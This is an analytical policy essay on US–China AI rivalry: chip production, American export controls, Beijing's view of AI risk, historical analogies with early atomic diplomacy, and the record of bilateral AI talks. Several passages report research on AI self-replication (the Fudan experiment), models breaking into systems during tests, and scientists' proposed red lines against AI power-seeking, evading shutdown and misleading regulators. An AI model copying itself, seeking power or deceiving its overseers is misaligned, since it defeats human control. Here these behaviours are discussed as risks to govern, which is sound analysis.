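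China's leadership wants people to use AI as well as build it. Its "AI Plus" programme is meant to spread the technology through industry, science, public services and government. Guidelines from August 2025 set targets of 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear what the percentages measure. In April 2025, Xi had told the Politburo to concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, where China was weakest.

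CSET describes the Chinese Communist Party's 2025 proposal as a long list of often unrelated priorities, from the economy to culture. Nothing in the Chinese plans gives AI the precedence over everything else that Stalin gave the bomb.

### What the factories produce

Chinese factories made 484.28 billion integrated circuits in 2025, up from 108.72 billion in 2015, according to Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*. Output rose by an average of about 16 per cent a year over that decade. It has since grown faster, reaching 497.6 billion in January to October 2026, up 23 per cent and already more than in all of 2025, according to industry ministry figures in Global Times' *China’s electronics manufacturing revenue rises 21.4% as AI demand supports growth* (2026).

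These totals are a poor measure of China's progress in AI, because most of the chips are cheap ones for things like cars and appliances. Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, shipped 572,000 of them in China in the first half of 2026. Chinese factories made 279.8 billion chips of all kinds in the same six months, according to the official count in 郑 (2026), *China's integrated circuit output rises 23.1% in first half*. Huawei therefore shipped about two AI chips in China for every million chips made there.

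Figures for AI chips alone are more informative. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarises a report by the research firm IDC on the first half of the year. Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers prefer, shipped 678,000 in China, down 44 per cent from a year earlier. Huawei, which had shipped just over 300,000 in the same period the previous year, had 28 per cent of the market. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 per cent, and three smaller Chinese makers had 12 per cent between them.

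IDC counted chips without adjusting for performance, and its figures don't show how buyers used the chips. A company can run a finished model for its customers on many weaker chips, but Chinese developers still mostly rely on Nvidia to train frontier models (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

The government plans to address this with spending. A development plan from September 2026 gives priority to AI chips and aims for China's large electronics manufacturers to have annual revenue above 30 trillion yuan by 2030 and to spend 3.5 per cent of it on research and development. Meeting both targets would mean spending more than a trillion yuan a year on research and development, or about $160 billion.

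### How the American controls work

The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips since October 2022. The first rules covered the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and also applied to many foreign companies whose products depended on American technology. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that fell just within the limits, which Washington then tightened.

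| Date | What Washington did | What Chinese companies could still get |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Banned the best AI chips and the tools to make them | Slower chips that Nvidia designed for China |
| October 2023 | Lowered the performance limits | The H20, a weaker chip again |
| April 2025 | Stopped H20 sales, then relented that summer | Chinese chips, and computing rented abroad |
| December 2025 | Agreed to sell the H200 under licence | The H200, if Beijing allowed it |
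| November 2026 | Restricted renting from data centres abroad | The H200 under licence, and small amounts of rented computing |

The H200 is much better than the H20 but a generation behind Nvidia's best. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

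Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent time on the same chip in Malaysia or Singapore. The November rule restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying controlled chips now needs a licence if they know the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H200s would reach it, and a frontier model takes many thousands of chips to train. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks smugglers are most likely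 to divert them.

The same rule repealed most of a January 2025 regulation that would have put some model weights under export control. The Trump administration had already declined to enforce that regulation. Washington has therefore concentrated on chips, which it can at least try to track.

Tracking Nvidia's chips is difficult. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said the diversion happened several steps down the supply chain, among Nvidia's "customers' customers' customer", and denied that Nvidia had knowingly taken part (AP, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Nvidia had tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed,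 a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms, and stopped selling to it after Megaspeed blocked some of the checks. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Justice Department is also investigating.

### Who is turning down the H200?

Bessent said in November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China tried to build its own chips, and that he thought China was probably many years behind. Chinese companies were still interested in the H200, and orders were low mostly because their government limited them.

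Washington had been willing to license Nvidia's H200 chip for months by July 2026, when a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month Beijing told leading AI companies that they could buy some. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026) adds that this was less than half of what the companies had requested. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

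Some companies may also have needed the H200 less because they could get better chips by other means. Senator Tim Scott opened the December hearing by citing reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If the November rule works, demand for the H200 might rise.

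Beijing's limits are stronger evidence of commitment than a lack of interest among companies would have been, because the government accepted slower progress for its own AI developers to guarantee customers for its chipmakers. Analysts quoted in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, saw the July purchases as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while self-sufficiency remained the goal.

This also affects what the United States can offer. Washington has already eased some chip controls, and Beijing took up only part of the offer, so offering more H200s would probably gain little in a negotiation. Offering Nvidia's newest chips might achieve more. So might offering the machines for making advanced chips, because they would help China become independent, but Washington is least willing to sell them for the same reason.

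### Did the controls create the drive?

Critics argue that the controls pushed China into building what it would otherwise have bought. Huang said in an interview that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Caixin Global (2025) says the controls spurred Huawei and another chipmaker, Cambricon, to expand their work. Huang, who has complained that the controls hand Huawei a $50 billion market, has an obvious interest in this argument, but Nvidia's share did fall.

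The controls can't have created the drive, since the Big Fund started eight years before they were imposed in October 2022 and the 2017 plan came five years before. Chip output had also been growing for years. The faster growth of 2026 doesn't prove much about the controls either, because Chinese officials attribute it to the worldwide AI boom and demand for memory chips. But American policy had strengthened the drive somewhat before 2022, because Washington began cutting Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019.

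The Chinese government already wanted self-reliance before the US export controls, which mainly changed the behaviour of Chinese companies. Before 2022 the state could pay for chip factories, but Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy Chinese chips when Nvidia's were better and easy to get. A chipmaker needs demanding customers to find out what is wrong with its product, and subsidies can't replace them. Once Washington might block the next shipment, even a company that cared nothing for national policy had a reason to keep a Chinese supplier.

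Relaxing the controls has not reversed the change. When Trump agreed to sell the H200, Beijing rationed it. If an American president offered chips in 2027, Beijing would have seen Washington ban a chip, allow it and then restrict renting within about two years.

None of this shows that the controls failed in their purpose, which was to slow China's development of frontier AI. Chinese developers are still short of the chips they need for training. A policy can slow a rival and also make it more determined. Whether the controls were worth it depends on how valuable the delay is and on whether China can make competitive chips before the delay stops mattering.

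### How the two programmes compare

In 1945 the bomb was the only use of the Soviet atomic project that could justify its expense, so giving up the bomb would have meant giving up the programme. Chinese planners want AI for manufacturing, medicine, administration and much else, as well as for the armed forces. A general halt would therefore be harder for China to accept than it would have been for Stalin, because China would lose far more than a weapon. But a narrow limit would be easier for China to accept, because a ban on one dangerous kind of system would leave nearly all of the industry in place.

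The Soviet decrees on the bomb were top secret, but the Chinese government published its 2017 plan on 20 July, and DigiChina's English version, *Full Translation* (2017), was available by 1 August. DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists "Open-Source and Open" as one of the plan's four principles. American officials today therefore have a much better idea of their rival's intentions than Stimson had. They know less about what the Chinese military does with AI, and a published target doesn't show how much money or attention it will get.

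Once the Soviets had found enough uranium, they could keep making bombs with no help from abroad. China's dependence on foreign chips lasts longer, because the best chips improve every year or two and a developer with old ones falls behind. But China can retaliate in a way Stalin couldn't. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* notes that by May 2025 China had answered the controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which Western manufacturers need. Each country can now hurt the other's industry, so a trade in supplies is at least possible.

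Private companies lead AI development in China, whereas they had no part in the Soviet bomb programme. China's 2017 plan describes AI development as "market-dominant", with the government responsible for planning, support and regulation. The Cairo Review overstates the difference when it claims that all the companies with China's most advanced models are civilian, with little or no connection to the military. The US Defense Department put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, though Tencent called this a mistake. The difference from 1945 is still large. Chinese companies asked for more than twice as many H200s as their government would allow, so some powerful people in China want more trade with the United States, although the government prevailed in that dispute. Stalin's scientists had no such interest, and no way to lobby for it.

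The last difference is that Stalin didn't seem to worry about the dangers of the technology itself, whereas Xi has said publicly that AI could be dangerous. Which agreements China might keep depends partly on whether he means it.

### Does Beijing take the dangers seriously?

China has been proposing international rules for AI since October 2023, when Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative calls for AI to stay under human control and for countries at every level of development to have an equal say. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi again called for human control of AI, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

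Sceptics think these proposals mostly serve China's position, and the texts partly support that view. The 2023 initiative opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains, which describes American export controls. An organisation in which every country has an equal voice would suit a government that offers open-weight models and training to poorer countries. Xi also risks very little by calling for global rules that Trump is certain to refuse. And "human control" may mean something different in Beijing, where the party wants to prevent AI from weakening its authority.

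The party's statements to its own officials are better evidence, because they do less for its image abroad. At the April 2025 Politburo session where he called for work on chips, Xi also said that AI brings unprecedented risks, and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety framework. The risks it lists to prepare for include AI systems that acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans, dangers that also worry researchers in California and London.

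Chinese scientists also study extreme risks directly. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software tools to act on a computer and told them to make working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in 50 per cent of its trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent. The researchers treated even the ability as a red line and called for international cooperation, though the result doesn't show that either model would try to copy itself without being told to. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. China presented its own AI safety body at the Paris summit in February 2025. The Cairo Review describes the body as a network of organisations that test models and study risks such as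 fraud.

We lack evidence that the Chinese government would sacrifice much to reduce these risks. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, so it is willing to delay products in an industry it wants to lead the world. But the assessments deal largely with political content. There is no public record of Beijing stopping a company from training or publishing a model because the model might help someone build a weapon or escape human control. This doesn't put China far behind the United States, where caution has mostly come from companies, which have delayed some releases on their own.

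Chinese leaders probably do worry about losing control of AI, as any government that cares so much about control might, but the worry doesn't seem very strong. They would also like rules that weaken American restrictions. A negotiator doesn't have to decide which motive is the real one if the terms serve both.

### Keeping the technology and limiting it

An agreement that required China to stop developing advanced AI, or to stay permanently behind the United States, would fail for the same reason Stimson's halt probably would have failed. Beijing has organised its economic plans around AI and has turned down useful American chips to avoid depending on Washington, so it is unlikely to accept needing Washington's permission to develop its own models.

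But a government can refuse to give up a technology and still accept limits on its use or on particular systems. The Soviet Union kept its bombs and signed the 1963 test ban. By Bessent's account, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent said this agreement had nothing to do with the two countries' competition. That seems right, because neither country has to train a weaker model or buy fewer chips to keep the promise. The promise was also easy to make because neither government can check whether the other is keeping it.

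Limits on particular systems would be harder. The two governments might agree that no company should release a model that can copy itself to other computers and evade shutdown. Chinese experts have already written about that danger, and the ban would not affect "AI Plus" or the chip programme. But someone would have to test the models, and Chinese companies would object to American testers. A cap on the number of chips used in training would be easier to check but would conflict with the policy of self-reliance. China has fewer good chips than the United States, so an equal cap set at China's present level would mostly restrict the Americans. Any higher cap would require China to show inspectors how many chips it has, including the smuggled ones.

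## Should early talks exchange science or discuss risks?

Early talks between Washington and Beijing could start with scientists exchanging findings, in the hope of building confidence between the governments. Or they could start with officials discussing what might go wrong with AI and what each country would agree not to do, while scientists kept most of their results to themselves. The people who wanted to approach Moscow in 1944 and 1945 suggested both, sometimes in the same memorandum.

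### What each kind of talk gives away

In March 1945 Bohr proposed combining open science with control. He suggested that a standing committee of experts follow new discoveries and recommend changes to the rules. By May 1948, with the UN talks stalled, he had concluded that openness had to come first. He proposed to the US Secretary of State an offer of immediate, mutual openness, with access to information "of any kind desired" about conditions in each country. He thought the countries that had pioneered atomic energy were well placed to make the offer because they had valuable information to give.

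Bush and Conant had a less hopeful reason for sharing. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they told Stimson in September 1944 that a free country could not keep the secret for long, so the government should release selected information. *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War* (Turchetti, 2020) quotes a memorandum they wrote later that month, which called free interchange of scientific information "a great step forward in removing some of the dangers to civilization".

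Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada tried a limited exchange of science in November 1945. In their declaration (Truman Library, 1945), they said that the basic science was already public, promised to publish more, and trusted that other nations would do the same, "thereby creating an atmosphere of reciprocal confidence". They would not share industrial know-how without enforceable safeguards. The Soviet government kept its own project secret. This counts against exchanging science in early talks, but not decisively, because the Americans were mostly offering what they had already published.

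Talks about limits can produce something concrete while requiring the leader to give up little. In the same month, Bush and Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, tentatively suggested that during negotiations the United States keep making the explosive material but announce that it would store it as plain bars and not assemble it into bombs. Inspectors could see the bars once a workable inspection system existed. The United States would lose only the ability to use the material without warning. Moscow would eventually have learned how much material there was, but until inspectors arrived it would have had only an American promise.

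| | Scientific exchange | Talks about dangers and limits |
|---|---|---|
| What the leader discloses | Findings and methods | What it fears, and what it would refrain from doing |
| What the leader loses | Part of its lead in whatever it shares | Little at first, then some freedom of action |
| What the rival learns | How to do something | What worries the leader, and where it feels exposed |
| What either side can check | Whether the shared results are right, but not what is missing | Only limits that leave a trace, such as stored material |

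Talks about risks soon involve science too. An official who warns a rival about a danger will have to explain how anyone knows it is real, and the explanation is usually scientific.

### The wartime exchange with Moscow

The Allies had already tried exchanging technical information with the Soviet Union during the war. Turchetti thinks their disappointment with that exchange helps explain why Bohr failed.

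Britain had benefited from its generosity towards the Americans. In September 1940 a mission led by Henry Tizard took Britain's best radar component and its early atomic research to Washington and asked for nothing specific in return. Close collaboration followed, though the two countries later quarrelled over atomic information. In 1942 Churchill offered Stalin an exchange of technical information, partly to soften the news that there would be no second front in Europe that year. Under the resulting agreement, each government would supply on request all information about weapons it was using or might use against the common enemy, or give a reasonable justification for refusing.

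Britain's agreement with the Soviet Union required each side to explain any refusal to share information. This caused trouble once the Quebec Agreement barred Britain from sharing atomic information without American consent. If Moscow asked about atomic energy, the British would have to explain their refusal, which would reveal that they had something to hide. The British proposed a three-way treaty without this requirement, but an American diplomat worked out their motive and Washington rejected the proposal. The British then let exchanges under the Soviet agreement dwindle by sending mostly low-grade information.

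American exchanges with Moscow over synthetic rubber went badly. In February 1942 the Soviets, who had a process for making it, offered to trade information, and the Americans refused. A committee under Bernard Baruch, later known for the Baruch Plan, criticised the refusal. By the time talks resumed in July 1943, American chemists had found another process and no longer needed the Soviet one. Carroll Wilson, an adviser to Bush, complained that the Soviets "got more than they gave". The British were also annoyed, because Moscow would not give them details of Kapitza's turbines.

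These complaints come from Western officials, and Turchetti works mainly from British and American records, so the account may leave out the Soviet side. Still, the episode suggests that a general promise to exchange information is a bad way to start. The same trouble would arise in AI if the two governments promised to share "safety research" and one then had to explain why it was withholding a result. A short list of agreed items would avoid this, since neither side would owe an explanation for withholding anything else.

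### Sharing a lock

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone without the code from setting off a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

Jeffrey Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) uses this and other cases to study when the United States helped rivals make their nuclear weapons and materials safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it for two reasons the sharing worked. Both governments saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

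Later locks were more closely tied to the design of the weapon. When China asked for help with them in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that explaining them would reveal too much about American warheads. American and Russian weapons laboratories did cooperate on guarding nuclear material for years after the Soviet collapse, which required repeated visits and considerable trust. This fits Ding's finding, as Hatz reports it, that sharing complex safety techniques takes much more trust than sharing simple ones.

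That kind of trust takes a long time to build with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how nuclear cooperation grew out of the political opening of the early 1970s, with the Americans ahead in every field and the Chinese eager to learn. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes how Stanford experts worked with Chinese colleagues from 2014 to 2020 on risks such as nuclear terrorism. The two governments had also opened a nuclear security centre together outside Beijing. NTI (2026) reports that ten years later, official engagement on nuclear security had broken down, and the experts who met at the centre in July 2026 were keeping an unofficial conversation going.

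Some ideas in AI safety are as simple as the early locks. For example, one laboratory can tell another in a paragraph that it lets outside specialists attack a model before release. But a lock that stopped anyone without permission from running a dangerous AI model would probably be of the complex kind. Its designers would have to build it into chips or the model itself, and a rival who understood it well enough to copy it might also learn how to break it.

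Ding has few cases, and governments owned the technology in all of them. The locks are also weak evidence for talking before a rival has the technology, because the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for more than a decade when it received the lock designs.

### Which AI safety research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues go through four areas of research and ask how risky it would be for rivals to cooperate in each. They use four criteria:

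- whether the work would advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere,
- whether it would help the rival catch up or pull ahead,
- whether it would expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid,
- whether it would give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival | Exposes other secrets | Opportunity for harm |
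|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues use "protocols" to mean written rules and good practices, such as company safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and standards for protecting model weights. Verification means ways of confirming a claim a developer has made, such as how much computing went into a training run. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, and infrastructure includes shared software and computers.

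Verification scores well because the two sides can decide beforehand what they will reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others photograph them from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors in a data centre could still notice things outside the agreement, such as the centre's security systems. A rival who helped design a verification method might also build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in public and paying people who find flaws.

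The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a precedent for limited scientific exchange between rivals. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear tests to compare ways of estimating the size of the explosions, without having to explain how the bombs worked. Their work helped the two governments complete a treaty limiting such tests.

The ratings are Bucknall and colleagues' judgements, not measurements, and they cover only the risks of cooperation, deliberately leaving the benefits to later work. This omission matters most for protocols, which are safe to discuss largely because they codify what everyone already knows. An American negotiator who chose topics by this table alone would pick those on which the two countries have the least to teach each other.

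Scientists also exchange a great deal without an agreement between governments. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the largest foreign partner of Americans working on AI safety. Political relations have worsened during these years of contact, so contact alone does not seem to build the confidence Bohr hoped for.

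### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in 2023, are Track 2 meetings of senior scientists from China and the West. Signatories of their statements include Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the first statement. Its signatories ask leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and recommend red lines that, "if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including every copy. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and again before release, that their most advanced models would not cross these lines.

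At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024 the scientists said what the lines should be. No AI system should be able to

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help,
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence,
- substantially help someone to design weapons of mass destruction,
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm,
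- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

It is impressive that Chinese and Western scientists agreed on anything this specific, but the lines are still too vague to enforce. The models at Fudan University copied themselves without help, but only after researchers had told them to, so readers could disagree about whether they crossed the first line. It is similarly unclear whether the American models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 crossed the line on cyberattacks, since the scientists did not define serious losses. The remedy is also incomplete because nobody can terminate every copy of an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For these models, the lines would have to apply before release.

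Wasil and Durgin found that experts in both countries describe much the same dangers. But they searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their findings can show that influential people in both hold these views, not how many do.

The scientists at these dialogues don't represent their governments, so they can speak frankly but can't promise anything. They can still influence research. At a later meeting in Venice, they named verification as a good subject for cooperation, and Bucknall and colleagues cite that meeting in choosing what to study. However, Bengio took part in the dialogues and is also one of that paper's 22 authors, so the agreement comes partly from the same small group of people.

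### What could go wrong

Research meant to make AI safer often makes it more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This makes the model easier to control and much more useful. American planners had a similar worry about atomic power. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which the State Department later published, argued that any country that could produce atomic energy for industry would be close to building a bomb. It recommended that the government guard the information needed for civilian use as closely as the know-how for the bomb.

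The Joint Chiefs' paper was right about the overlap, but its rule would have prevented almost any cooperation. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, concede that safety and capability are deeply intertwined in AI, but still think the two governments can strike a balance, as they did with nuclear technology. Negotiators could do this by leaving out training techniques. Judging by the ratings from Bucknall and colleagues, a new training technique might improve a model a lot, while a method for confirming how many chips a developer used does almost nothing to improve one.

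The rival may also come to gather information rather than to cooperate, as Stalin meant to do with scientific exchange. A Chinese delegation could include people sent to find out how American laboratories work. This is a strong objection to open-ended exchange but a fairly weak one to sharing a short list of items. The United States would have been content for Moscow to have the early locks even if it got nothing back, and it could apply the same test to every item it brings to a meeting with China. It might also learn something from the exchange, since the Soviets were ahead in synthetic rubber in 1942 and Chinese developers now have methods for running models cheaply that American companies have copied.

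Talks about risk have the opposite weakness, because two governments can agree that AI is dangerous and then do nothing about it. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, both governments accepted that many AI risks are international and "best addressed through international cooperation", but the declaration did not require any company to change anything. Defenders of such statements can reply that officials have to agree on what worries them before they can agree on what to do, and that an empty meeting does little harm. That is a fair defence of a first meeting, but it gets weaker with each later one. It would be better to pair the words with a visible step, as Bush and Groves wanted to do with the bars. Brundage and Werner suggest that Washington could, on its own, pay to fix flaws in open-source software used around the world.

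### One test, shared in two ways

Suppose an American laboratory has a good test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon. Specialists have written several hundred questions and planning tasks, with answers and a marking scheme. The laboratory has worked out how to get the best performance from a model, for instance by removing its safeguards and giving it access to scientific software. It has decided not to release any model that scores above a set threshold.

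If scientists exchanged the whole test package, Chinese testers could use it immediately, but they would also have questions and answers showing which knowledge matters most for a weapon. The techniques for getting the best performance from a model could improve Chinese models at other work. Anyone who wanted to build a model with the dangerous ability could use the score as a guide. If the questions reached developers, a model might be trained on them, and nobody could then trust its result. The Americans would know that China had the test, but not whether it ran the test honestly or on which models.

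In a discussion of risks, the Americans would keep their test questions secret. They would explain what kind of help from a model they consider dangerous, such as troubleshooting a failed experiment rather than repeating a textbook, and at what point they would hold a model back. They would ask what Chinese developers do at the same point. China would learn the outline of the test and what the Americans fear, but almost no biology. But both sides could say they test carefully without either knowing what the other meant.

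The two governments could do better by combining the approaches. Each could write its own secret test, run it on the same ten older open-weight models, and give the other only the scores. If both tests ranked the models similarly, each side would have some reason to take the other's warnings seriously. If the American test marked three models as dangerous and the Chinese test marked none, the experts would have a specific disagreement to discuss. Neither side would reveal much, because anyone can download and test these models. A false score would be hard to tell from a bad test, but it would at least show up as a disagreement.

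New models are harder to test fairly. American testers can download China's open-weight models on the day they come out and check whether Beijing is keeping a promise about them, but Chinese testers can only send questions to the public versions of closed American models. A refusal may show only that a safeguard is working, not what the model could do without it. To make the arrangement fair, the Americans would have to let Chinese tests run securely on their models. Bucknall and colleagues point to early work on secure systems that keep the test questions private, and such a system would also have to protect the model's weights. By Ding's reasoning, rivals can share such a complex technique only after they have worked together for some time, so the two governments' planned testing exchange would do better to start with older models.

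Bush hoped to start with an exchange among biologists, which he saw as "an entering wedge" for dealing with the bomb. Wellerstein explains that Bush chose biology because biological warfare no longer looked likely in that war, so people could discuss it fairly openly while the bomb was still secret. The position is reversed with AI, because scientists discuss models in public and the biology is the sensitive part. A test of whether a model copies itself or resists shutdown would make a better wedge, since the test's designers could explain it in full without teaching anyone how to make a weapon.

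## What have US–China AI talks achieved so far?

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to talk about AI but have rarely done so. Officials held one session in Geneva in May 2024 and the next in New York in September 2026. The two countries' presidents met six times between November 2023 and November 2026. The results are a statement about nuclear weapons, an official dialogue, a planned channel for reporting incidents, and an understanding about military AI known mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description.

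A result of the talks is worth more if it binds both governments, if each can check that the other is complying, and if it has changed how either behaves. No result so far meets all three standards.

### Biden and Xi, 2023 and 2024

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Biden wanted China to restore the military contacts it had cut off in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. Xi objected to American export controls and sanctions but agreed to restore the contacts. The two leaders also agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI, but they announced no date or agenda for those talks.

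The Geneva session followed six months later, on 14 May 2024. The American officials came from the National Security Council and the State Department. The Chinese foreign ministry's head of North American affairs led China's delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology controls. The Chinese complained about those controls and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI rules. Each government published its own account of the session. They held no second round while Biden was president, but they did co-sponsor each other's non-binding AI resolutions at the UN General Assembly that year.

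Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. American diplomats had worked on the statement for a year, while relations over nuclear weapons got worse. In July 2024 China suspended separate nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

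The United States gave up nothing in Lima, because its published policy had required human involvement in nuclear decisions since 2022. The statement is also narrow. A president would still count as the human in control if an AI system generated the warning that missiles were on their way and that there were ten minutes to respond. Neither government lets the other inspect its nuclear command system, so neither can check that the other is keeping its promise.

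### Busan and Beijing

Trump returned to office in January 2025, and for the next 20 months officials held no formal talks on AI. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, mainly to end a trade fight. Trump wanted China to resume rare earth exports, and Xi wanted lower tariffs and fewer export restrictions. Their truce capped American tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 per cent, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Xi named AI as one of several promising areas for cooperation, but the two sides announced nothing on it.

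Trump and Xi went further in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing to start talks between their governments. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the session reportedly planned for September as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump's administration. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the Beijing meeting had helped make discussion of AI more pragmatic. The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

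The two countries had different reasons for wanting the talks. Asia Times (2026) expected the September agenda to focus on the risks of frontier models and on protecting intellectual property, an American complaint. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), former American officials gave another reason, which was that talks would show Washington something of China's advances and vulnerabilities. Stalin had similar hopes for scientific exchange, and Chinese officials may find this motive as unwelcome as the Americans found Stalin's. Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. At a conference in Shanghai, China had just announced AI partnerships with 28 countries.

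### One dialogue with two names

The September session took place on Sunday the 20th at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the delegations, and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also took part. China's Ministry of Commerce called it the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. The day's talks also covered tariffs and critical minerals. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Bessent focused on setting up the incident channel. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two sides planned to discuss specifics in November.

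Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where he said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House*, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and that Greer said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

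The two governments published separate lists of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the White House and State Council texts, and *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) also includes the Chinese wording.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
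| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

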